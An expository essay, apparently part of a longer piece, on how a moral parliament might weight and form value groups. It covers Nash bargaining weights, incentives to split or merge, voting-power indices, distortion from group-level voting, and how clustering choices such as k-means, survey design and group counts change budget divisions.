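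A power of c is a natural choice if only the groups' relative sizes matter. Let f(c) be the bargaining power of a group of c people, with f(1) = 1. Making every group k times as large then leaves the ratios between their bargaining powers unchanged, so f(kc)/f(k) = f(c)/f(1), which means f(kc) = f(k) × f(c). If a larger group also never has less bargaining power than a smaller one, f(c) must be c^α for some α ≥ 0.

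Setting α = 1 weights groups by headcount, and setting α = 0 weights them equally. With α = 1/2, a group's weight is the square root of its size. The supporters of A, B and C then have weights of √60, √30 and √10, or about 7.7, 5.5 and 3.2, and the Nash formula divides the budget in those proportions.

| α | Division (A/B/C, in %) | A's share if its supporters form two groups of 30 | Weight per supporter of C, relative to a supporter of A |
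|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3/33.3/33.3 | 50% | 6 |
| 1/2 | 47.3/33.4/19.3 | 55.9% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 60/30/10 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 78.3/19.6/2.2 | 64.3% | 0.17 |

The third column shows what A's supporters get if they split into two equal groups that both still want A. A group of c people has weight c^α, so two groups of c/2 people have a combined weight of 2 × (c/2)^α, which is 2^(1−α) times as much. Splitting doubles the total weight when α = 0, multiplies it by 1.41 when α = 1/2, and leaves it unchanged when α = 1. When α is greater than 1, splitting lowers the total weight, so groups gain by merging instead. Only headcount weighting (α = 1) gives people no reason to split or merge, which is the clone independence of the weighted Nash formula expressed in terms of a group's incentives.

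Splitting can increase a group's total share even if the parts are very unequal. With α = 0, a single supporter of A who forms her own group gives A a second delegate, which raises its share to a half. The parts needn't want exactly the same thing. Suppose "A" was the organiser's label for global health, and half its supporters want to fund malaria nets and the other half vaccines. If the organiser gives them separate delegates, each of the four causes gets a quarter of the budget, and health as a whole again rises from a third to a half.

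B's and C's supporters can split too. When α is below 1, a group's members have the most total weight if each forms a group of one, because weight per person is c^(α−1), which is largest when c is 1. If everyone does this, all hundred people have weight 1 and the division is 60/30/10 again. So if people can choose their own groups, any α below 1 may lead back to the parliament of persons. A lower α would make a lasting difference only if someone else draws the boundaries, and that person's choices would affect how the budget is spent.

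### The square-root rule

The best-known argument for α = 1/2 comes from the statistician Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 considered how to weight countries' votes in the United Nations. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) describes his reasoning. The members of each constituency vote yes or no, and their delegate votes with the majority. A voter changes the outcome only if the others in her constituency are evenly split and her delegate's vote is decisive in the assembly.

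If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to say yes or no, the probability that a constituency of n people splits evenly, so that one vote decides its position, is about √(2/(πn)). That is roughly 0.8% for ten thousand people and 0.08% for a million. The second constituency is a hundred times larger, but a voter's chance of deciding its position is only ten times smaller. Voters in both constituencies therefore have the same influence over the final result when the larger one's delegate is ten times as likely to be decisive as the smaller one's, and making that delegate a hundred times as likely would give the larger constituency's voters too much influence.

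The conclusion depends on people voting independently, with each equally likely to vote either way. Kurz and colleagues instead let the assembly choose from a range of policies, such as levels of a tax, and assume that people in the same constituency tend to have similar preferences. Each delegate takes the position of the constituency's median voter. If the constituencies are large, one voter's influence over her delegate is inversely proportional to the constituency's population, so voters have equal influence only if delegates have power in proportion to population. In constituencies as large as most real ones, even a weak tendency to agree is enough to produce this result.

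*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) applies this distinction to policy areas. Square-root weights may suit competition policy, where differences between countries can be small or unstable. Linear weights may suit agriculture or fisheries, where some members are landlocked and others are islands.

Value groups are even less like Penrose's constituencies than countries are. A designer puts people in a group because their values are similar, so their views on an issue will rarely be independent. All sixty supporters of A want it funded, so there is no chance that they will split evenly over it, and Penrose's argument gives no reason to weight their delegate by the square root of sixty.

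Similarity matters in the same way if the aim is to maximise total welfare instead of equalising influence. Kurz and colleagues report that square-root weights are best for welfare if voters' preferences are independent, and proportional weights are best if the members of each constituency agree perfectly. They also cite Koriyama and colleagues (2013), who gave a different reason for weights that grow more slowly than population. If each additional decision that goes a person's way is worth less to her than the one before, an extra win is worth more to someone in a small group, because members of large groups get their way more often.

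That is a good reason to limit large groups in a parliament that decides many issues by majority vote. It is a weaker reason under the Nash formula, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and an extra 1% of the budget already adds more to the logarithm for a cause with 10% than for a cause with 60%. Reducing the large group's exponent as well would count the same consideration twice.

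Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, study a setting closer to a moral parliament. Their delegates seek an agreement that everyone can accept, though any winning coalition could enforce its own, and the theory is based on the Nash bargaining solution. According to Kurz and colleagues, Laruelle and Valenciano found in related work from 2007 that delegates need bargaining power proportional to the size of their constituencies for the results to be unbiased, which corresponds to α = 1.

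### Degressive proportionality

The European Parliament gives larger countries more seats but fewer seats per person, a principle called degressive proportionality. In the version that the Parliament proposed in 2007, which Pukelsheim examines in *Putting Citizens First*, the smallest country gets six seats and the largest gets 96. Germany, with 82.4 million people, had about 204 times the population of Malta and 16 times as many seats. In the formula c^α, these ratios correspond to an α of about 0.52, close to a square-root rule.

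Pukelsheim objects that no allocation satisfies these conditions for some sizes of parliament. With 27 countries and 164 seats, each country gets six seats and Germany gets the 163rd. The last seat can go only to Germany or France, because a less populous country may not have more seats than a larger one. Either choice breaks the rule that a member from a larger country may not represent fewer people than a member from a smaller one. Each German member would represent fewer people than a French member if Germany got the seat, and each French member would represent fewer than a British one if France did. The real allocation also broke this rule after heads of government granted Italy an extra seat. Each Italian member then represented 804,818 people and each Spanish member 810,339, although Italy had the larger population.

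He prefers to give every country six seats and divide the rest in proportion to population, up to the maximum of 96. A similar rule in the budget example could give each group ten units of weight and divide the other seventy by headcount, so that A, B and C would have 52, 31 and 17. Groups would still have an incentive to split, because each new group gets ten units. If A's supporters formed two groups of thirty and the total stayed at 100, they would have 56 together, instead of 52.

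Value groups might split up to gain seats, which countries can't easily do. The Parliament's reason for the six-seat minimum, to leave room for the main parties across the political spectrum in even the smallest country, also applies less well to value groups. The ten supporters of C agree about the budget, so one delegate can express their view, and extra weight would only give that view more influence.

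### Weight and voting power

Under the Nash formula, a group with twice the weight of another gets twice the share of the budget, but voting power isn't always proportional to weight. If the three group delegates in the budget example vote by simple majority with weights of 60, 30 and 10, A's delegate decides everything. With square-root weights, any two delegates can outvote the third, so all three have equal power even though A's delegate has more than twice the weight of C's.

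The usual measure of such power is the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to voting. If voters join a coalition in random order, a voter's index is the probability that adding their weight brings the total up to the quota needed to win. The Banzhaf index is instead the number of coalitions that a voter can turn from losing to winning, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

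Splitting can raise or lower a voter's power. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) consider three voters with weight 2 each. With a quota of 6, 5 or 4, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. One then splits into two voters with weight 1 each.

If the quota is 6, every voter is still necessary, so the four voters now have equal power and the two halves together have 1/2 of the total. This is the joint-bargaining paradox in reverse, because unanimity gives each voter one veto regardless of weight. If the quota is 5, one of the halves is decisive only when it comes third, after both voters with weight 2. That happens in four of the 24 possible orders, so the halves' combined power falls to 1/6. If the quota is 4, it stays at 1/3.

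These gains and losses are the largest possible with three voters. Aziz and colleagues prove that in a game with n voters, splitting in two multiplies a voter's Shapley–Shubik power by at most 2n/(n+1) and at least 2/(n+1). For n = 3 the limits are 1.5 and 0.5, as in the example. For n = 100, splitting could nearly double a voter's power or reduce it to about 2% of what it was. For the Banzhaf index, the proven upper and lower limits are 2 and 1/n.

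Splitting can also raise a voter's power under one index and lower it under the other. Suppose one voter has weight 2, four have weight 1, and the quota is 5. If the largest voter splits in two, its total Shapley–Shubik power falls from 2/5 to 1/3, while its total Banzhaf power rises from 5/17 to 1/3. Absorbing another voter's weight never reduces a voter's Shapley–Shubik power, but it can reduce Banzhaf power. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard under either index, so no known efficient method works in every case. That may discourage manipulation in a large assembly, but a parliament with three blocs is small enough to check by hand.

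Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, allow any number of splits. They compare the combined power of the voters who hold several votes with their share of all the votes. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, these voters' power is never more than twice their share of the votes, but it can be far less. For example, a voter with 99 of 100 votes has only half the power if a decision needs all 100 votes and someone else holds the last one. Under the Banzhaf index, the ratio of these voters' power to their share of the votes has no upper limit.

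If every vote in an assembly belongs to a separate voter, all voters have equal power. The sixty supporters of A would then have 60% of the power in a parliament of persons at any quota, whereas a single delegate for the group would have 100% under simple majority. But if the sixty always vote the same way, A wins every vote in both parliaments. Gafni and colleagues explain that splitting a voter may not change its influence over decisions then, but can change how much it can demand in return for support. The index assumes that any of the sixty might join a coalition without the others, so it describes them well if each delegate can bargain independently, but not if they act as a bloc.

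Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting avoids these effects as long as the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, because a lottery has no quota to reach.

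## What happens when a group's members disagree

Suppose the organiser of the budget example pools the thirty supporters of B with the ten supporters of C, perhaps because their value profiles look alike, and gives their delegate weight 40. A's delegate keeps weight 60. An extra 1% of the budget for B benefits thirty of the group's members and does nothing for the other ten, so the delegate needs a rule for combining its members' utilities into a single utility.

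### Averaging, multiplying or following the majority

If the delegate averages its members' utilities, its own utility is (30b + 10c)/40, or 0.75b + 0.25c. A sum given to B raises this average three times as much as the same sum given to C, so the delegate requests nothing for C. The Nash product is then a^60 × (0.75b)^40, which is largest when A gets 60% and B gets 40%. C's supporters lose the 10% they had in the parliament of persons to B, and A's supporters are unaffected.

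A delegate who follows the majority of the group also asks only for B, because thirty of the forty want that. The two rules agree here, but averaging also depends on how strongly people care. If the organiser decided that each supporter of C cares four times as much as a supporter of B, an averaging delegate would maximise 30b + 40c, and C would get the whole 40%. Averaging inside a group therefore requires comparisons between people that the Nash formula avoids.

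The delegate could also apply the Nash formula inside the group and maximise the geometric mean of its members' gains, (b^30 × c^10)^(1/40). Raising this to the power of the delegate's weight, 40, gives b^30 × c^10. The full product is again a^60 × b^30 × c^10, so the division returns to 60/30/10.

The three rules also treat compromises differently. Suppose a fourth cause, D, is worth nothing to A's supporters, but everyone in the pooled group values it 0.7 or 0.8 times as much as their own cause. A still gets 60% of the budget under every rule, and the group's 40% goes as follows.

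| Delegate's rule | No cause D | D worth 0.7 | D worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | B 40 | B 40 | D 40 |
| Geometric mean | B 30, C 10 | B 6.7, D 33.3 | D 40 |
| Majority | B 40 | B 40 | B 40 |

The averaging delegate switches to D only when D is worth more than 0.75, the average value of spending on B. The majority delegate never switches, because thirty members always like B a little better.

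### Why multiplying restores the parliament of persons

The result for the geometric mean holds for any population and any way of grouping it. Let x_i be person i's gain over the disagreement point, and let a group have n members. If the delegate's gain is the geometric mean of theirs, it equals

(x_1 × x_2 × … × x_n)^(1/n).

With headcount weighting, the Nash formula raises this to the power n, which gives x_1 × x_2 × … × x_n. Multiplying these products across all groups gives the product of everyone's gains, as in the parliament of persons. The two parliaments therefore rank all outcomes alike, even if the members of a group differ and the organiser assigned people to groups at random.

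Both parts of the recipe are necessary. Chae and Heidhues (2004) describe the solution in *A group bargaining solution* as a Nash solution both within and across groups, but it gives all groups equal weight. Bergantiños and colleagues write it as a single product in which each person's gain has the exponent 1/n, where n is the size of that person's group. If A's supporters form one group and B's and C's supporters form another, A gets 50% of the budget, B 37.5% and C 12.5%. B and C share their group's money in the right proportion, but the group of forty has as much weight as the group of sixty. Weighting groups by headcount multiplies each exponent by n, so every exponent becomes 1.

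The disagreement point can also change the result. Suppose the pooled group could still spend 20% of the budget if talks with A failed, although none of its members could spend anything alone. If the group's delegate counts only gains beyond that 20%, the formula divides the other 80% in the ratio 60 to 40. A gets 48%, B 39% and C 13%. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) finds the same problem more generally. When two societies bargain, and each subtracts what it could achieve without the other, the product contains extra terms that don't appear when all their members bargain together. A moral parliament's designer can avoid this by subtracting each member's own fallback before multiplying, and by giving groups no fallback.

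### The price of multiplying

To match the parliament of persons, a delegate who multiplies members' gains must also treat uncertainty in an unusual way, by working out each member's expected gain before multiplying. Suppose a lottery gives the group's 40% to B with probability 3/4 and to C with probability 1/4. The expected gain is 0.3 for each member who favors B and 0.1 for each who favors C, and the geometric mean over all forty members is 0.228. The geometric mean of the actual gains, by contrast, is always zero, because some members get nothing whichever cause wins.

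Such a delegate violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for choosing as if maximising expected utility. One of these, independence, requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* retells an example about a married couple choosing between moving to Boston, which the husband prefers, and Atlanta, which the wife prefers. Suppose that his gain and hers are 6 and 2 in Boston, 2 and 5 in Atlanta, and 10 and 1 in San Francisco. The products are 12 for Boston and 10 for Atlanta, so the couple choose Boston. If there is also a 50% chance that they will have to move to San Francisco whatever they choose, their expected gains become 8 and 1.5 for Boston, and 6 and 3 for Atlanta. The products are now 12 and 18. The couple switch to Atlanta because San Francisco would suit the husband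 so well that fairness now favours the wife's choice.

Scott Garrabrant, who developed the example, accepts this consequence and rejects the axioms in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022). Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that if the members and their delegate do all satisfy the axioms, and the delegate is indifferent whenever every member is, then the delegate's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

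This is a serious argument for averaging, but it has less force in a parliament that uses the Nash formula between delegates, because the parliament as a whole already violates independence. Making each delegate consistent wouldn't make the parliament's decisions consistent. Averaging at both levels would, but the parliament would then give the whole budget to A.

### Parts of one agent and separate people

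In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts about decisions that maximise geometric means, Garrabrant (2022) also shows what can go wrong when a delegate adds up desires that give no weight to one another. His example concerns someone who is two thirds devoted to saving the world and one third to playing video games. There are five types of world, and an hour's effort in a world of type 5 is five times as likely to save it as an hour in type 1. She chooses p_i, the share of her time she would spend on saving the world if she were in type i.

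The part of her that wants to save the world has power 2/3 and utility p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5, leaving out a constant that doesn't matter. The part that wants to play has power 1/3 and utility 5 − p_1 − p_2 − p_3 − p_4 − p_5, the total time left for games. The Nash solution is to always play in types 1 and 2 and never in types 3, 4 and 5.

Garrabrant thinks it is a mistake to give the whole playing part a single utility function. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every world, but someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world she is in. He therefore divides the playing part into five components, each with power 1/15 and utility 1 − p_i in its own world. The solution is now p_i = (i − 1)/i.

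| Share of time spent saving the world | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One playing component, power 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five playing components, power 1/15 each | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

The combined power of the playing components is still 1/3, but every world now has games, and total playing time rises from 2 to about 2.28 out of 5. The single component traded all play where saving the world was easiest for play where saving it was hardest. Five separate components can't make that trade, because play in type 1 has no value to the component in type 5.

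The arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose five valleys have one resident each, and ten outsiders want to cover as much land as possible with solar panels. Valley 5 is five times as sunny as valley 1. Each resident cares only about keeping her own valley clear. If the residents share a delegate with weight 5 who averages their utilities, the outsiders cover valleys 3, 4 and 5 completely. If each resident has her own delegate, or they share one who multiplies their utilities, the resident of valley 5 keeps a fifth of her valley clear.

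Garrabrant's justification applies less directly to the residents. He argues that if the person could choose before learning which world she was in, her wish to play would give her a reason to spread the games evenly, but the residents already know where they live. Their case against averaging is still at least as strong, because the resident of valley 5 loses her land for someone else's benefit, while the person in Garrabrant's example takes a gamble that might have gone her way.

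In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), another post in the series, Garrabrant asks more generally where to average and where to multiply. He thinks of a cluster that averages as a single person whose parts are "allowed to exploit each other", while multiplying between clusters protects each one. If the clusters are too large, one member with enormous utilities can take everything. If they are too small, an agent may divide its actions in proportion to their utilities and never maximise anything. He thinks the right boundary depends on the context, and leaves open where to draw it for families, countries or the whole species.

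In a reply to the post, one reader suggested averaging among members who are willing to sacrifice for each other and whose gains and losses can be measured on the same scale. A couple who share their finances, for example, may be happy to choose the larger benefit, whichever of them receives it. To apply this test, the organiser would have to ask C's ten supporters whether they would give up their 10% so that B could have 40%. The organiser couldn't infer the answer from similar value profiles, because people can care about the same kinds of things without being willing to sacrifice for one another.

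### The same kind of values, but rival aims

Two people can even have identical value profiles and want incompatible things. Suppose Alice and Bob both put their own family far above everything else. A profile that lists "family" without saying whose is the same for both. But Alice wants the money for her family and Bob wants it for his, so they have different utility functions.

Imagine that forty people of this kind replace the supporters of B and C in the budget example, and that they share a delegate with weight 40. The delegate still secures 40% of the budget under any of the three rules, but the rules divide it very differently:

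- An averaging delegate has no preference about who gets the money, because the total is the same if one family takes it all.
- Under majority rule, any twenty-one members can split the money among their own families, at 1.9% of the budget each, and leave the other nineteen with nothing.
- A delegate who multiplies gives every family 1%, as in the parliament of persons.

The organiser could also tell the delegate to demand the same amount for each family. That works for money but fails if the members all want the same house.

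Self-regarding people don't always conflict. If each of the forty wants clean air for their own children, cleaner air for the whole city helps them all, and one delegate can represent them. They become rivals when a benefit to one leaves less for another. To find out whether people can share a delegate, an organiser therefore has to compare how they rank actual outcomes, which is a separate problem from how to sort them into groups.

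### Majorities of majorities

Majority rule inside groups can also let a minority of the population win. Suppose 100 people form five groups of 20 and must choose between X and Y. Eleven people in each of three groups favour X, and everyone else favours Y. Three of the five delegates then vote for X, which wins with the support of only 33 people. With many large groups, the share needed falls towards a quarter. In 101 groups of 101 people, 2,601 supporters out of 10,201 could win.

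The Nash formula weakens this result but does not remove it. If X and Y are causes that share a budget, and each delegate asks only for what its majority wants, X gets 60% of the budget although 33% of the people support it. If each group instead combines its members' views with the geometric mean, X gets 33%.

These numbers arise only when people happen to be grouped in an unlucky way. If the organiser grouped people by their views on X and Y, X's supporters would be in groups of their own. But when a parliament decides many issues, some will usually divide its groups, because people with similar values overall can still disagree about a particular question.

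A group could instead divide its weight between the options in proportion to its members' votes. With headcount weighting, this gives X 33 votes and Y 67, the same as a direct vote. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), however, in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, model groups that set their own rules for casting their weight in a vote between two options. They prove under fairly general conditions that giving all the weight to the majority's choice is best for a group's members on average, whatever the other groups do. Yet if every group has less than half the total weight, some other combination of rules would make all the groups better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each group gains influence at the expense of the rest.

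Proportional division isn't always better. In one of their examples, a small group does better when every group gives all its weight to its majority than it would under proportional division or a direct vote. But when there are many groups, and their preferences are independent of one another and favour neither option in advance, proportional division is better for every group than any other rule they could all share. Their calculations for the US Electoral College support this result, though all but two states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner. States would have to agree on proportional division, whereas the designer of a moral parliament can impose it.

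### How much welfare a favourite per group can lose

With more than two options, groups can also lose welfare by reporting only their favourite. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019) measure this loss in *The distortion of distributed voting*. In their model, each voter's utilities add up to 1, each group chooses one option, and the option chosen by groups with the most combined weight wins. The distortion is the worst-case value of the highest total utility any option offers, divided by the winner's total utility.

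Their worked example has seven voters, split into groups of three, two and two. Each group's weight equals its size, and each group chooses the option with the highest total utility for its members.

| Voters | Group | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3, each | first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 5, each | second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7, each | third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
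| Total | | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The first group chooses c over a by 1.2 to 1.1, the second chooses a, and the third chooses b. Since the first group has the most weight, c wins with a total utility of 1.4, although a would have provided 3.9.

This loss comes from reducing each group's preferences to a single favourite, not from averaging. If the delegates passed on their groups' average utilities for all three options, and the parliament weighted them by headcount and added them up, option a would win. It would also win under the Nash formula with the same averages and a disagreement point of zero, because b and c give the second group zero utility.

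The worst-case distortion is much larger. For k groups of equal size and m options, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that it is 1 + mk/2 if groups choose the option with the highest total utility, and 1 + 3m²k/4 if they choose the one with the most first-place votes. With five groups and six options, these are 16 and 136.

The figure of 16 comes from an example with six options and five groups of twenty people. Members of one group are almost indifferent between the options but slightly prefer a. Members of another group care only about b. The other three groups each have a different favourite, worth just over 0.5 to every member, and b is worth just under 0.5 to them. All five groups choose differently, and a wins the tie. The total utility of a is about 3.3, while that of b is about 53.3, or roughly 16 times as much.

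Such a tie would be rare. If two groups are almost indifferent and choose a, while the other three each have a different favourite and value b at just under 0.5, a wins without a tie and the ratio is about 5.5. Even this case requires several groups to share a second choice that none of them reports.

Groups of unequal size can make things worse. If groups of 60, 30 and 10 people have equal weight and choose among six options, the bound for groups that maximise their own total utility is 46, compared with 10 for three equal-sized groups. The group of ten can then impose an option it barely prefers on the other ninety people, who get nothing from it.

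*Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023) examines whether a better way of combining the groups' choices would reduce the loss. Methods that don't use chance don't help much. Their worst-case loss still grows in proportion to mk, the number of options times the number of groups, as long as each group chooses the option all its members like best whenever there is one. Drawing one group's choice at random removes the dependence on the number of options, but the loss still grows with the number of groups.

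If the groups also make their own choices by lottery, the effect of grouping can disappear. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove this for point-voting schemes, which are lotteries where an option's chances depend on its positions in the voters' rankings. The simplest one draws a voter at random and picks her favourite. Drawing a group with probability proportional to its size, and then one of its members at random, gives every voter the same chance of deciding as before. In a population of 100, that chance is 1%.

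Losses are also smaller when preferences have more structure. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, place people and options in a space where distance measures disagreement, and try to keep people's average distance to the winner small. If the groups know all the distances, this average need never be more than three times what it would be for the best option, for any number of groups and options. Suppose the options are at 0 and 2 on a line, one group is at 1, and an equally large group is at 2. The first group is indifferent and may choose 0, which may then win the tie between the groups. The voters' average distance from 0 is 1.5, three times their average distance from 2.

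If the groups know only how their members rank the options, the lowest distortion that a rule without randomness can guarantee is somewhere between 7 and 11, compared with 3 for a single pool of voters. If the rule inside groups has distortion α and the rule between groups has distortion β, the combined distortion is at most α + β + αβ. The best available rules have α = 3 and β = 2, which gives the upper bound of 11.

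Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025) narrowed several related bounds in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, but not this one. They found that a lottery used only between groups lowers the guarantee to 5 − 2/k for k groups, or 4.6 for five. If both stages use lotteries and n people are split into equal groups, the guarantee falls to 3 − 2/n, the same as the known guarantee for drawing one person from the whole population.

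## Sorting people into value groups, and how many

The organiser in the budget example knows which cause each person supports, so sorting the hundred people takes no effort. In a real population, she would have to infer the value groups from people's answers to questions. She would have to choose the questions, how to score the answers, how to measure the distance between two people, a method for grouping people who are close together, and the number of groups. Different reasonable choices can put the same person in different groups, which can change what the causes receive.

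### Methods of grouping people

The most familiar method is k-means, where k is the number of groups. *On the stability of the Brazilian presidential regime* (2020) uses it to find deputies in Brazil's lower house who voted alike. The computer picks k people at random and treats their positions as the centres of the groups. It assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean position of its members, and repeats these two steps until the centres hardly move. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between people and their groups' centres. A bad random start can lead to a poor grouping, so analysts usually run the procedure many times and keep the best result.

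Analysts often transform the answers before sorting people into groups. *Voter Coalitions and democracy in Decentralized Finance* (2022) looks for blocs among the token holders who govern MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lending system. It standardises the votes and then applies principal component analysis, which replaces many questions with fewer combined scores that preserve most of the variation between voters. Keeping 95% of the variation required 115 scores.

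Latent class analysis uses a statistical model instead of distances. The model assumes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden types and that each type has its own probability of giving each answer. A computer searches for the type sizes and answer probabilities that make the actual answers most likely. Each person then has a probability of belonging to each type, such as 70% for one and 30% for another. Analysts who need clear-cut groups assign each person to their most likely type.

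In Q methodology, participants arrange a few dozen statements on a grid, from most agree to most disagree. Researchers then use factor analysis to find people with similar arrangements, and treat each common pattern as a shared viewpoint. Q studies usually have few participants, chosen for their variety, so they can show which viewpoints exist but not how many people hold them. That is enough to give each viewpoint one delegate with equal weight, but weighting delegates by headcount would also require a survey of a representative sample.

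### How one added question moves a tenth of the budget

Suppose the organiser doesn't know who supports which cause and has only a survey with one scale. A's sixty supporters score 0 on it, B's thirty score 8, and C's ten score 10. She wants two groups and uses k-means. Putting n people and m people at distance d from each other into one group adds

nm/(n + m) × d²

to the sum of squared distances. Joining B with C adds 30 × 10/40 × 2² = 30, while joining A with C adds 60 × 10/70 × 10², or about 857. Joining A with B would cost even more, so B and C share a group.

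Now she adds a second question, on which B's supporters score 12 and everyone else scores 0. The squared distance between B and C rises from 4 to 148, so joining them would add 1,110 to the within-group sum of squares. A's and C's supporters answer the new question alike, so joining them would still add only 857, and k-means puts them together.

A joint delegate who averages its members' utilities again asks only for the larger camp's cause, so with headcount weighting the first survey produces a 60/40/0 split and the second 70/30/0. C's supporters get nothing either way, and the tenth of the budget they would have had in a parliament of persons goes to A or B depending on one question. A's supporters would have good reason to lobby for the second question, and B's supporters to oppose it.

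The grouping depends on the scale as well as the questions asked. If B's supporters had scored 10 on the second question instead of 12, the figure for joining B with C would have been only 780, and C would have stayed with B. To stop a question with a wide range of scores from dominating, analysts often divide each question's scores by their standard deviation, which is 4.2 for the first question here and 5.5 for the second. This puts C back with B. But if the survey asks the second question twice in slightly different words, and everyone answers both versions the same way, C moves back to A.

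| Survey | Cost of joining B and C | Cost of joining A and C | Division (A/B/C, in %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question only | 30 | 857 | 60/40/0 |
| Both questions | 1,110 | 857 | 70/30/0 |
| Both, standardised | 37 | 49 | 60/40/0 |
| Both, standardised, second one asked twice | 73 | 49 | 70/30/0 |

Nobody changes their mind about the budget in any of these cases. The organiser could avoid the problem by using delegates who multiply their members' gains. If those delegates are weighted by headcount, they reach 60/30/10 however she groups people. If she prefers averaging, she needs a reason to think her questions are the right ones.

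### Choosing the number of groups

The number of groups can matter even more. On the one-question survey, the results for one, two and three groups are as follows.

| Groups | Sum of squared distances | Division (A/B/C, in %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,764 | 100/0/0 |
| 2 | 30 | 60/40/0 |
| 3 | 0 | 60/30/10 |

The elbow method is a common test used to find the point where adding groups stops making much difference. Adding a second group removes 98% of the squared distance and adding a third removes the rest, so this test favours two groups.

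Another test, the silhouette, compares a person's average distance to the other members of her group, a, with her average distance to the members of the nearest other group, b. Her score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it approaches 1 when she is much closer to her own group. The average score is 0.965 for two groups and exactly 1 for three, because all members of each group would then give identical answers. Three groups score better on this test, so C keeps its tenth. With latent class analysis, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the answers and penalises it for each additional parameter.

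These tests measure how well groups summarise answers, but not what someone loses when she has to share a delegate. Merging ten people into a larger group adds little to the squared distance because there are only ten of them, but they may lose everything they would otherwise have received.

Even similar elections can produce different numbers of groups. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) lists the number of voter clusters in dozens of participatory-budgeting elections, where residents vote on how to spend public money. The numbers range from one to seven and don't simply follow turnout. An election with 121 votes had five clusters, while one with 361 had two. The paper also covers residents of Austin, Texas, who said how they would change the city's budget. It shows the average changes each group wanted when these residents are split into two clusters, and again when they are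 split into four.

*Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023) makes clustering part of the decision. The organiser chooses a distance measure and a number of groups, k-means forms the groups, and the procedure looks for a compromise between the groups' central opinions. If every group counts equally and the compromise is the average of their central opinions, the result on the one-question survey is 4.25 with two groups and 6 with three, compared with an average of 3.4 over the hundred people.

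### What surveys of values find

The best-known list of values for such surveys comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 he distinguished ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the circle into nineteen values and tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries.

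Schwartz's types are kinds of values. Each person has a score on every type, so an organiser still has to sort people by their scores. The length of the list affects how she sorts them. The refined list of nineteen values divides universalism, one of the original ten, into three (tolerance, concern for all people and concern for nature) but leaves hedonism whole. If every value counts equally in the distance between two people, universalism's share of the scores rises from one in ten to three in nineteen, while hedonism's falls to one in nineteen. People who disagree about universalism then end up relatively further apart, as B's supporters did when the survey included the same question twice.

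Countries are a poor substitute for value groups. In 2011, Ronald Fischer and Schwartz compared three sets of data: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 respondents in 19 European countries, and 84,887 respondents to the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and most of the variation was between people in the same country. Only conformity values seemed likely to be both shared within a country and different between countries. A parliament with one delegate per country would therefore give people with very different values the same delegate.

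Vladimir Magun, Maksim Rudnev and Peter Schmidt applied latent class analysis to European Social Survey answers and sorted Europeans into five classes. Countries were internally diverse, but the share of people in each class differed between them. A class that combined openness and concern for others was more common in northern and western Europe. An organiser could use these classes to seat five delegates, although the same survey can support other numbers.

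Groups can also shift over time. *Do two parties represent the US?* (2017) sorted respondents to a US ideology survey into two clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes the answers come from a mix of bell-shaped distributions. The cluster centres were further apart than the average Republican and the average Democrat, so delegates for the clusters would have been further apart than delegates for the parties. In 1990, though, one cluster was far to the left of the average Democrat and the other lay between the two parties. The gap alone doesn't prove that Americans form two distinct groups, because a two-cluster model finds two centres even when opinions form a continuum.

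### How Polis forms groups

The online platform Polis sorts people by their opinions while they are still voting. An organiser, called the convener, posts short statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on them one at a time, and can add statements of their own. Polis reduces the votes to two dimensions with principal component analysis, groups people with k-means, and shows everyone a map of the result. Governments in Taiwan, Austria, Finland and elsewhere have used it for public consultations.

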